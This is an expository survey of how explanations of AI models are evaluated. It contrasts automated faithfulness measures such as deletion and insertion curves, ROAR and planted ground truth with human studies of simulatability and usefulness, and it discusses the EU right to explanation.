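# Automated and human evaluation of model explanations: what each can establish

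## What it means to evaluate an explanation

A modern AI model is a program that learned its behaviour from data and stores what it learned as a very large set of numbers. A person can learn almost nothing from reading those numbers about why the model produced a particular output. Researchers in the field of explainable AI try to provide explanations, which are accounts of why a model gave an output or of what some part of the model does.

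Evaluating an explanation means judging its quality, which has several separate aspects. For example, an explanation that matches the model exactly can still confuse every reader, and one that persuades every reader can be false. Researchers use two kinds of evidence to evaluate explanations. Automated measures are scores computed without human participants. Human studies are experiments in which researchers give people explanations and record how they perform or what they think.

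### The main forms of explanation

An input attribution gives each part of the input a score for how much it contributed to the output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a well-known attribution method designed to work on any classifier, meaning any model that sorts inputs into categories. LIME makes many copies of an input with pieces missing, records the classifier's output on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, with the copies closest to the original counting most. If a model predicts that a patient has flu, LIME might score "sneeze" and "headache" as supporting that prediction and "no fatigue" as opposing it. For images, the scores usually appear as a heatmap over the picture.

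Language models can also write out their reasons. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered yes and explained that a BLT contains bacon and that people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork.

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the output to change. In the standard example, from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), a lender refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000, and the explanation is that an income of £45,000 would have secured it. This explanation does not describe the model's internal workings. Wachter and her co-authors, who were writing about data protection law, saw this as an advantage because the applicant learns what to change and the lender keeps its system private.

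Other explanations describe a part of the model instead of a single output. A neuron is a small computing unit inside a model that becomes active on some inputs and not others. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, GPT-4 wrote a short description of each of the 307,200 neurons in an older model, GPT-2. An example of such a description would be "Activates on full stops", which leaves open what the activity is for. The neuron might signal that a capital letter comes next, or it might count sentences.

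*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces the circuit, or group of parts working together, that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Internal features that represent Dallas activate features for Texas, and these combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones instead, the model answered "Sacramento".

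### Three levels of evaluation

*A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposed the scheme that most of the field uses to sort its tests. Its three levels differ in who takes part and what the participants do.

*Application-grounded* evaluation tests explanations with the intended users doing their real work. For example, doctors diagnose patients with the help of the explanations, and researchers check whether the doctors catch more errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted the benefit compared with a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by other humans help with the same task.

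*Human-grounded* evaluation tests explanations with people on a simplified task. Lay participants might choose the better of two explanations or predict what the model will output. They cost less than specialists, and there are far more of them.

*Functionally grounded* evaluation needs no human participants. The researcher chooses a formal definition of a good explanation and computes a score from it, such as how few features the explanation uses, or how much the output changes when the researcher deletes the words that a heatmap ranks highest. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought these scores were most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the kind of explanation being scored, a condition that later work has often dropped. They made exceptions for immature methods and for cases where a human experiment would be unethical.

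The meaning of "proxy task" has changed since 2017, when Doshi-Velez and Kim used it for tests without humans. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) used it for a simplified task that replaces the real work the explanation should support, a meaning that suits human studies better. In their experiments, participants doing the proxy task saw a plate of food and its fat content and predicted what an AI would decide about it. On the real task, they saw the AI's recommendation and explanation and decided for themselves whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. People have to study the explanation to do a proxy task, but they can ignore it in real work.

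### Faithful, plausible, understood, useful

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. Other authors call much the same thing "correctness" or "fidelity". Any explanation shorter than the model loses information, so Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Faithfulness is also hard to observe, because nobody has a list of the model's true reasons to check an explanation against. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a 2026 thesis, describes the existing tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

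Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. According to *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), researchers usually measure it by comparing the words an explanation highlights with the words human annotators marked, or by asking people directly.

Understanding is a property of the reader. Buschmeier (2023), in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, separates comprehension, or knowing that something is so, from enabledness, or knowing how to do or decide something. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026), drawing on earlier work by Speith and colleagues, defines a person as understanding something if they have one or more of the abilities that go with understanding it. This definition is more practical for experiments because abilities can be tested. An explanation is useful if it makes the reader better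 at their own task.

A single text classifier shows how all four differ. Ribeiro and colleagues trained one to sort newsgroup messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism, and it classified 94% of the held-out messages correctly. When they ran LIME on one of its predictions, the words that mattered were "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the classifier had picked up an accident of the dataset. The explanation is absurd as an argument about religion, and it would score near zero in a comparison with human highlights. It was still very useful to the people who had built the classifier, because it gave them reason not to trust the 94% accuracy.

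Now keep the classifier and change the explanation. The variants that follow are thought experiments.

- A heatmap over "God" and "scripture" would satisfy nearly every reader. It would be false, and it would lead them to trust a classifier that fails as soon as the stray header words disappear.
- A printout of every number in the classifier would be perfectly faithful, a point Chen and colleagues make about raw model weights, and hardly anyone could do anything with it.
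- Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heatmap that lights up random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would come to distrust the ugly ones and make better decisions, having learned nothing true about what drives the classifier.
- Suppose the heatmap marked some other header word, one the classifier ignores but which nearly always appears beside "Posting". A reader could learn to predict the classifier's labels from it while being wrong about the cause. If the reader's job is to judge whether a message really concerns atheism, predicting the label does not help much either.

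Whether the last reader "understands" the classifier depends on which ability counts as understanding. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case from an experiment. Some participants predicted a simulated AI's decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used.

Someone who sees only the "Posting" heatmap also cannot tell whether the classifier behaves oddly or LIME has misreported a sensible one. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a general limit of visual inspection. It is one reason tests of faithfulness check an explanation against the model instead of asking a panel of readers.

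### Predicting the model

Human studies often test understanding by prediction. In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output on a new input. An explanation's simulatability is how well it lets a reader make this prediction.

The version in the 2017 proposal was to show someone an input and its explanation and ask them to predict the model's output. But many explanations give the answer away. A LIME display, for example, includes the model's predicted probability. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, redesigned the test to prevent this. Their participants first studied 16 examples with the model's predictions but no explanations, then predicted its output on 16 or 32 new inputs. Next, they studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the model's output on the same new inputs again. The change in accuracy between the two rounds is the effect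 of the explanations. Hase and Bansal also balanced the items between cases the model got right and cases it got wrong, because otherwise a participant could score well by giving the true answer and ignoring the model.

Counterfactual simulatability is how well an explanation lets its reader predict the model's output on an altered version of the explained input. Doshi-Velez and Kim had pictured people working out what edit would change the output. Hase and Bansal made the edits themselves and asked for predictions, which is easier to run at scale. Chen and colleagues then took the idea to written self-explanations. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. Their main score, called precision, is a fraction:

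precision = (altered inputs where the reader's inference matches the model's answer) ÷ (altered inputs where the explanation allows an inference)

A companion score, generality, is one minus the average similarity between pairs of those altered inputs, so an explanation scores higher if it covers varied cases. Precision can catch an explanation that is factually correct but misleading about the model. GPT-4's explanation in the BLT example was correct about Morocco, but it would lead a reader to expect GPT-4 to agree that pork belly is hard to find in Casablanca, and GPT-4 said it was not. In the study's data, precision did not correlate with plausibility.

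Precision alone doesn't show that an explanation helped, because a reader might have guessed the answer without it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore asks the predictor twice, first without the explanation and then with it. If x is the original input, y the model's answer, x′ the altered input, e the explanation and P the predictor, the two predictions are P(x, y, x′) and P(x, y, e, x′). Only e has changed, so any gain is due to the explanation. The first score is the explanation-free baseline, and a simulation result reported without this baseline is hard to interpret.

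Researchers disagree about what a good simulation score is evidence of. Chen and colleagues treat simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor has to be human. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses it to capture usefulness. Baer and colleagues use it as a proxy for understanding. This last reading seems the safest, because the test measures the reader's ability to predict the model. A faithful explanation may score low only because it is hard to read, and the score may not reflect usefulness because few people have predicting the model as their actual job.

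### The two-step chain

Most evaluation relies on a two-step argument that the explanation matches the model and that this match helps a person. Baer and colleagues describe the argument this way and observe that there is a large literature on automated measures for the first step, while the second is "largely untested". Researchers nonetheless report a higher faithfulness score as if it meant a better explanation for users.

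The second step, from faithfulness to usefulness, could fail in several ways. A gain in faithfulness may be too small for anyone to notice, or it may fall in a part of the explanation that readers skip. People may also learn enough from a slightly wrong explanation that correcting it adds nothing, in which case faithfulness matters only below some threshold. The classifier printout is the extreme case, since it is perfectly faithful but doesn't help users. Jacovi and Goldberg's punctuation heatmap helps people without matching the model at all, so an explanation's success with users doesn't prove that it is faithful.

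### How rarely people take part

Automated measures dominate the evaluation of explanations, mostly for practical reasons. Doshi-Velez and Kim pointed out that even a modest human experiment takes time, money and approval from an ethics board. A program can score thousands of explanations overnight, and another laboratory can repeat the computation. Human ratings are less consistent, and Dembinsky and colleagues cite evidence that ratings of the same explanation shift with the task and with the rater's cultural background. Their review found 362 publications on automated measures, which they sorted into 41 groups. Some sets of explanations, such as one of 307,200 neuron descriptions, are too large for people to rate by hand.

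*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reports how rarely explanation methods are tested with people. With a professional librarian, the team searched a large database of published papers and preprints and found 18,254 on explainable AI. Only 253 had titles or abstracts with terms suggesting a human study. The team read those and found that 128, or 0.7% of all the explainable AI papers, had evaluated an explanation method with people.

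The figure is probably too low, because a paper counted as having no human study if its abstract used none of the search phrases, even if the body described one. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would bring the share to only 7%. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model answer fixed questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It found user studies in 11% of the papers and claims to have tested faithfulness in 56%. On a sample of 25 answers, the researchers agreed with the language model 88% of the time. The survey did not cover conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. For machine-learning research, about one paper in ten seems a fair estimate.

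Some of those studies also provide little evidence. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues accepted, 13 did not report how many people took part, and many asked participants little more than a yes-or-no question about whether they found the method explainable. Evaluation outside the literature looks similarly limited. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Four had run a user study, eight had either not checked faithfulness or assumed it, and 15 said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation.

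## Claims about the model and claims about people

The shortage of human studies matters only for claims that need them. A researcher who reports that a heatmap marks the words a classifier depends on is making a claim about the classifier, which she can check by running the classifier. If she adds that the heatmap helps moderators do their job, she is also making a claim about moderators, which the same check can't support.

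### Why a score without a reader cannot establish usefulness

Faithfulness depends on the explanation and the model, while understanding and usefulness also depend on the reader, the task and the setting. Suppose a bank explains a loan decision with a ranked list of forty weighted features. The bank's engineer may use the list to find a bug, while the applicant gets nothing from it. The explanation and the model are the same for both readers, so any score computed from those two alone is also the same and cannot measure usefulness.

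One reply is to make the score account for the reader. Researchers already do this in a small way when they count the "information units" in an explanation to estimate whether it will overwhelm people. But someone has to choose the unit, and Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, point out that deciding which information is "necessary" may require a task-specific definition or answers from the readers themselves.

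A score that ignores readers might also correlate with how useful explanations are to them. Only human studies could show this, and the correlation might weaken once developers began optimising for the score.

It is also unclear how well such evidence would apply to a new purpose. Liao and colleagues asked 35 experts in explainable AI and 32 crowd workers with investment experience to imagine someone using an AI application for a particular purpose, such as auditing it or making a decision with its help. For each purpose, the participants rated the importance of 12 criteria on a five-point scale. For auditing, faithfulness scored highest, at 4.66, while comprehensibility scored 3.60. For getting a first sense of what an AI can do, comprehensibility scored 4.24 and faithfulness 4.10. Completeness, meaning coverage of everything the model uses, scored 4.28 for auditing and 3.34 for decision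 support. The experts' ratings varied with the purpose of the explanation, but not significantly between hiring, medicine, lending and the other applications in the survey.

Two criteria scored highly for every purpose, though few existing methods support them: an explanation should convey the model's uncertainty and the explanation's own limits. Experts rated tailoring explanations to the individual at 3.14 overall, while crowd workers rated it at 3.88. This difference is some reason not to rely on researchers' guesses about what readers want.

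The survey collected opinions about imagined situations from small samples, and Liao and colleagues warn that the sizes of the differences may not carry over to behaviour. People could rate faithfulness highly and then never check for it. The survey is decent evidence that priorities change with the purpose, but weaker evidence for any exact order. Liao and colleagues also suggest using the ratings as weights to combine scores into one total for each purpose, which seems premature.

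### Why approval cannot establish faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg make the reverse argument. People cannot see a model's computation, and if they already understood how it reached its output, they would not need an explanation. A panel that rates an explanation as accurate must therefore be comparing it with something else, most likely how a sensible person would have reasoned, which makes the rating a measure of plausibility. The same objection applies to answer keys that people write. People highlight text according to how the task ought to be done, but a faithful explanation of a mistaken output should often look wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. In that setting, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the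 worst possible outcome.

A real experiment comes fairly close to Jacovi and Goldberg's invented case of the punctuation heatmap. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reanalysed a study in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Compared with no explanation, heatmaps made with LIME raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and heatmaps that highlighted words at random raised it by 7 points (95% confidence interval 3 to 10). Perhaps any highlighting made the participants read more closely or take the AI more seriously. But random highlights carry no information about how the model works, so the improvement is not evidence of faithfulness.

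Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, considers what happens when a field selects its methods by human ratings. She distinguishes descriptive explanations, which match the model as closely as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some of that match to suit the reader's expectations or preferences. People trust and understand a model more easily when it fits what they already believe, so past some point explanations earn higher ratings by agreeing with the reader's mistaken picture of the model. Publication makes this worse, because journals and conferences favour the top-scoring methods and other researchers copy them, possibly without knowing why they scored well. Herman argues for this mechanism without data on which methods won out, but it is plausible.

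Her main remedy is to separate the two jobs. A researcher first builds the most faithful explanation the format allows and checks it automatically, then simplifies it for people. For example, the researcher might fit a decision tree forty levels deep, then remove everything below the tenth level. This order lets the researcher measure how much faithfulness the simplification loses.

Jacovi and Goldberg's rule against human judgement in tests of faithfulness does not exclude every test that uses people. They list forward simulation, in which people predict a model's output, among the ways to check an explanation against the model's decisions. It is acceptable because researchers score the predictions against the model's actual outputs and don't ask participants what they thought of the explanation.

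Automated tests do not observe a model's reasoning directly either. Jacovi and Goldberg found that the tests in use rested on three assumptions:

- **Same predictions, same reasoning.** If two models always give the same outputs, they reason in the same way, so a method that explains them differently is unfaithful.
- **Similar inputs, similar reasoning.** If a model gives similar outputs on similar inputs, its reasoning was similar, and the explanations should be too.
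- **Independent contributions.** Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes separately. Tests that delete highly ranked words depend on this.

None of these assumptions is safe. Two programs can sort every list identically by different methods, and the effect of "not" in "not good" depends on the word "good". One bad case is also enough to show that a method isn't always faithful, but showing that it is would require checking an enormous number of inputs. Every explanation simplifies, so a determined critic can expect to find a bad case. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose degrees of faithfulness, judged for a particular model and task or for a region of inputs. A method might be faithful enough for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering.

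### When a calculation can rule out a benefit

An automated analysis can't prove that an explanation will help people, but it can sometimes show that no explanation could help them. Guo and colleagues take this argument from decision theory and apply it to explanations.

They begin by specifying a decision: the actions available, the unknown state of the world, and a utility for each action in each state. They also need to know how often each state occurs together with each thing the reader might see. Then they imagine an ideal reader who knows all these frequencies, updates her beliefs correctly and always takes the action with the highest expected utility. If V is what she sees, her average score is

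R(V) = the average, over all values v of V, of the highest expected utility any action has given v

If she sees nothing, she has to choose the same action in every case, and her score is R(∅). Nobody who sees only V can score higher than R(V) on average, because she already makes the best possible use of V.

Let X be the input, Ŷ the model's prediction and Z an explanation that a fixed procedure computes from X and Ŷ. Guo and colleagues prove that

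R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

The explanation doesn't help the ideal reader, because she could have worked it out from what she already had. If X includes everything the model saw, the prediction doesn't help her either, and no reader with any such explanation can do better than R(X). Anyone who already acts sensibly on the base rates can therefore gain at most R(X) − R(∅).

Guo and colleagues illustrate the framework with a doctor deciding whether to do a biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease is worth 1, a biopsy on a healthy patient is worth 0, and no biopsy is worth 0.5. Suppose that 40% of patients have a shadow on their scan and 70% of those have the disease, while 20% of patients with clear scans have it. Overall, 40% of patients then have the disease.

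- Without the scans, a biopsy for everyone scores 0.40 and a biopsy for nobody scores 0.50, so R(∅) = 0.50.
- With the scans, the best policy is to biopsy only the patients with shadows, so R(X) = 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.58.

A doctor who relies on the scan can score no higher than 0.58, even with a heatmap over it. A doctor who overlooks a quarter of the shadows scores 0.56, so a heatmap that drew her attention to them could raise her score by up to 0.02.

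Now suppose that only 45% of patients with shadows have the disease. A biopsy for one of them is worth 0.45, less than the 0.5 for leaving them alone. The best policy is never to biopsy, with or without the scan, so R(X) equals R(∅). The scan still carries information about the disease, and a heatmap might describe the model perfectly. But we can tell without testing any participants that the heatmap can't improve the choices of a doctor who already declines to biopsy.

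An explanation can help real readers even when it can't help the ideal reader, because real readers don't extract everything from the input. Guo and colleagues describe one kind of imperfect reader who in effect sees a blurred version of the input and can get the same information more easily from the explanation. Another kind has the right beliefs but chooses among the actions with some random error. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) compares people with a similar benchmark, without assuming that they meet it.

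Actual readers often learn much less from an explanation than an ideal reader would. In one demonstration by Guo and colleagues, the reader had to tell from a model's internal features whether its training data had included toxic comments. Three features gave an ideal reader nearly all the available information. The actual reader, the language model Qwen3-14B standing in for a person, gained only 2 percentage points of accuracy from three features and 4 from five.

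The calculation is more informative if researchers first collect some decisions from people without explanations, because they can then estimate how much of the available value those people already capture. In the hotel-review study, unaided people captured about a fifth of it, and the explanations helped. Guo and colleagues also reanalysed a study of sentiment in product reviews, where the explanations contained almost nothing useful beyond what the unaided decisions already reflected. In that study, the explanations' measured effects ranged from a loss of 2 percentage points to a gain of 1. The calculation fits both results, but Guo and colleagues made it after the results were known.

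Several conditions limit what it can rule out.

The reader may have information the model lacks. A doctor who has examined the patient, for example, can exceed a ceiling computed from the scan alone. Guo and colleagues suggest checking whether the ideal reader does better when she sees people's decisions as well as the model's input. If she does, those decisions contain information that the input doesn't, and the ceiling has to include it.

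An explanation can also be useful when it carries almost no information about the case. A note that the model is often wrong contains no information about whether a particular patient is ill, but it may lead the doctor to trust her own examination. A low R(Z) − R(∅), which measures the value of the explanation alone, therefore doesn't show that the explanation is useless.

Some people start with a score below R(∅). In the second version of the example, a doctor who biopsies everyone scores 0.30 and could gain 0.20 from anything that stopped her from doing so. Guo and colleagues regard such results as a sign of a badly designed task, because telling her the base rate would have been enough to stop her.

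The hardest problem in practice is estimation. Every scan is unique, so an ideal reader fitted to a sample of scans could memorise them and score perfectly. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar inputs. But a ceiling for grouped scans may not hold for a doctor who sees the originals, so the reliability of a finding of "no possible benefit" depends on how well the inputs are grouped. The method is most convincing for decisions that rest on a few simple features.

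### The evidence each claim needs

| Claim | Evidence from the model | Evidence from people |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation matches the model | Tests that change the input or the model's parts, over a stated range of inputs | None |
| One method is better than another | Sufficient if "better" means more faithful | A comparison on the same task if "better" means better for users |
| Readers understand the model | Its actual outputs, as the answer key | Predictions or other tests of ability, with an explanation-free baseline |
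| Readers make better decisions | A ceiling on the possible gain | Decisions with and without the explanation, assigned at random and scored against the truth |
| Readers rely on the model appropriately | A set of outputs known to be right or wrong | How often they accept the right ones and the wrong ones, counted separately |
| A concept label means what it should | Which inputs activate the neuron, including inputs that separate rival labels | Which inputs people think the label covers |
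| An affected person received an intelligible explanation | Proof that it describes the procedure actually used | Whether people in that position can understand and use it |

A claim that an explanation matches the model needs a stated range of inputs, because explanations of a model's parts often fail outside the data that produced them. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that a claim about a model's mechanism should be falsifiable, reproducible across runs and able to predict new behaviour. They cite a refusal feature that researchers identified on chat-formatted text but that failed to generalise to ordinary web text.

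Ranking explanation methods takes more data than most papers collect. In the hotel-review study, LIME heatmaps, similar examples and random heatmaps improved accuracy by 10, 8 and 7 points respectively. Each clearly beat no explanation, but their confidence intervals overlap so much that the data provide little basis for ranking them.

Guo and colleagues also show how to rank explanations by their information when people disagree about the utilities. Doctors, for instance, weigh a missed diagnosis differently in younger and older patients. One explanation is more informative than another only if the ideal reader does at least as well with it in every possible decision. For a yes-or-no state, it is enough to check every probability between 0 and 1 at which the decision-maker might switch from one action to the other. If each explanation does better at some of these thresholds, neither is more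 informative overall. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the more informative explanation may not be the one that helps people most.

Better decisions and appropriate reliance are easy to confuse. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and people working with it are right 75% of the time. An explanation that persuades them to accept every output raises their accuracy to 80%. Their decisions have improved, but their overreliance is total because they now accept every wrong output. This can't be detected from average accuracy, so the study has to measure how often people accept right and wrong outputs separately. Liao and colleagues add that the usual simulation test does not measure whether an explanation conveys the model's uncertainty. They suggest asking people which of the model's predictions are doubtful and comparing their answers with the truth.

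Automated tests can check only part of a concept label. Lee and colleagues imagine a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish with the masculine "el", and a neuron that causes this choice. In their toy training data, every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. The labels "doctor" and "male" therefore fit the neuron equally well, but only "doctor" would mean that the model infers gender from a profession. More examples of the same kind can't show which label is right. A researcher needs inputs that fit only one of the labels, such as a male nurse or a woman who is a doctor. An automated test of the neuron's activity on those inputs can rule out at least one label.

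Even if the label "doctor" passes every earlier test, readers may not understand the word in a way that matches the neuron's activity. If the neuron is active for surgeons and dentists but inactive for people with doctorates in history, the label will lead some readers to expect the wrong activity. Checking this requires asking people which examples they would count as doctors. Their answers show how they understand the word, but evidence about the model still has to come from the neuron's activity.

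### Intelligibility as a legal requirement

One of these claims has practical importance in European law, where the main authority is the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment rated her a poor risk. The firm that produced the assessment told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent also showed that she had very good credit, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

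An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought the firm had to give her extensive information, including the mathematical formula, the exact value she had received for each factor, and a year's worth of scores from the same rule so that she could check the answer.

The Court of Justice held that people subject to such decisions have a right to an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. The explanation must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is concise and intelligible enough to meet this standard. The Court said it could be enough to tell the person how far different data about her would have changed the result. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and her co-authors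 proposed for the same law.

"Actually applied" is a requirement of faithfulness and "intelligible" is a requirement about readers, so an explanation needs both kinds of evidence. The firm's "equal weighting" was easy to read and would probably have done well with a panel of raters, but it did not account for the refusal. The formula would have been accurate but of little use to most customers. A counterfactual can be checked against both requirements, because an auditor can change the customer's data and rerun the assessment, and a study can test whether untrained people understand the explanation.

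Such a study would still not settle the legal question. The judgment does not require proof that a particular customer understood, and an average over participants couldn't provide that proof. The Court derives the standard from the purpose of the right, which is to let the person express a view on the decision and contest it. This suggests it would be better to test whether people can identify something to challenge when given a mistaken decision and its explanation than to ask them whether the explanation was clear.

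The EU's AI Act contains a related right. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person significantly and adversely affected by certain decisions based on a high-risk AI system can obtain from the organisation using it "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right. Because the privacy ruling concerned decisions based solely on automated processing, Article 86 should matter most where a human official decides with an AI's help. An explanation of the model alone would then be incomplete because it would leave out how the official used the output.

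Under the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the Act applies in general from 2 August 2026. Lawmakers postponed the chapter containing the rules that define a high-risk system, but Article 86 is not in that chapter. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the requirements on the systems that Article 86 covers. The right in Article 86 is formally in force, but it is doubtful that anyone can do much with it before then.

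The required content of an explanation under Article 86 is also unsettled. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the Court's standard carries over, because both laws use the word "meaningful" and both rights exist to protect other rights. On its reading, the explanation must enable people to recognise a possible breach of the Act, such as biased data or missing human oversight, and to complain about it. This is an advocacy group's argument by analogy from a ruling on a different law. If courts accept it, a faithful and readable account of the model's output would not be enough, because a person could fully understand it without learning that nobody had checked the system.

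## Automated tests of input attributions

Researchers have three main ways to check an input attribution against the model. They can remove the parts of the input that the attribution ranks highest and see whether the output changes. They can set up a case where they know what the model uses. Or they can scramble the model and see whether the attribution changes too. Most of these tests are several years old, and much of the work in 2025 and 2026 has examined the tests themselves.

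### Removing what the attribution ranks highest

Suppose a classifier gives a film review a 0.90 probability of being negative, and an attribution ranks "dull" and "wooden" as the two most important words. When a researcher deletes both words, the probability drops to 0.35. When she keeps only those two words, it is 0.80. If f(x) is the probability for the full review and R is the pair of words, the two standard scores are

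comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R) = 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone) = 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10

Comprehensiveness should be high, because deleting words that the classifier depends on should lower the probability. Sufficiency should be low, despite its name, because a small difference means that the two words are almost enough by themselves. An explanation can do well on one score and badly on the other. If the review also contained "tedious", and any one of the three words was enough for the classifier, deleting "dull" and "wooden" would barely change the probability. Both scores would then be close to zero, which is good for sufficiency but bad for comprehensiveness.

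Researchers also have to choose how many words count as "top-ranked", so they usually average over several cut-offs. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) traces both scores to a 2020 benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues, who used the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens (words or pieces of words). *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) applies the same scores to language models with cut-offs from 10% to 50%.

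A deletion curve also takes account of the order. The researcher removes features one at a time, starting with the most important, and records the output after each step. The area under the curve is the average of these outputs:

deletion area = (1/L) × the sum, for k = 1 to L, of f(x without the top k features)

where L is the number of steps. Suppose that deleting "dull" gives 0.60 and then deleting "wooden" gives 0.35. The average is 0.475. If another attribution put "wooden" first, and deleting it gave 0.80, the average would be 0.575. Lower is better, so the first attribution wins, although comprehensiveness for the pair is 0.55 either way.

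An insertion curve instead starts from an input with little information and restores the most important features first, so a larger area under the curve is better. According to *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026), image tests usually set deleted pixels to zero but start insertion from a blurred copy.

Other measures use the attribution's values as well as its ranking. To compute infidelity, a measure from 2019, the researcher makes many small changes to the input, uses the attribution to predict how far each one will move the output, and averages the squared errors.

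### Retraining after removal

A photograph with pixels blacked out is unlike anything the model was trained on, so the model's output may fall whether or not those pixels mattered. This can reverse a result. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) found in *F-Fidelity* that completely random explanations sometimes did better on a standard removal score than explanations that matched the known answer.

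One partial remedy is to remove fewer pixels, as in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2024), which stops its deletion curves once 15% of the pixels are gone. A more ambitious remedy is ROAR ("remove and retrain", 2019). The researcher removes the top-ranked pixels from the training images, trains a new model on what is left, and measures its accuracy. Because the new model was trained on images with missing pixels, the gaps themselves should no longer cause errors. If its accuracy still falls sharply, the removed pixels must have carried information that the rest of the image could not replace.

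But retraining changes what the test measures. Suppose the original model recognises dogs by their ears, and the attribution correctly highlights them. A model retrained on images without the ears may learn to use tails and do just as well, which would count against the correct attribution. Gevaert and colleagues leave ROAR out of their comparison because it measures what is informative in the data more than what a particular model uses. The removed pixels can also reveal the class by their shape. If an attribution method picks out birds precisely, removing those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole that the new model can learn to recognise. The procedure also takes a lot of compute, because every attribution method needs its own retrained model.

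Zheng and colleagues instead fine-tune one copy of the model on inputs with random parts missing, up to a fixed share of the input. The test then removes a random selection of the top-ranked features, never exceeding that share. The explanations aren't used in training, so they can't leak information, and the same copy can be used to test every explanation method.

To check the new score, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to the output of a good attribution method, so they knew the correct order of the resulting methods. On images, text and time series, their score recovered this order better than earlier measures did. The score still tests a fine-tuned copy of the model, so the result applies to the original only if both rely on the same features.

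### Planting a known answer

Another approach is to test attributions on data where the correct attribution is known in advance. It isn't known for ordinary photographs, since a bird classifier may be using the background instead of the bird. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. The scenery is unrelated to the label, so any importance given to it is a mistake. For time series, *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) adds a distinctive pattern to a background signal and records its location.

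There are two common ways to score the match:

- **Intersection over union** keeps the highest-ranked pixels, usually as many as the planted shape contains, and divides the area they share with the shape by the total area that either covers. If the shape has 100 pixels and 60 of the top 100 fall inside it, the score is 60 ÷ 140, or 0.43. A common pass mark is 0.5.
- **Attribution share** adds up the importance inside the shape and divides it by the total. This score also registers faint highlighting elsewhere, which the first one throws away.

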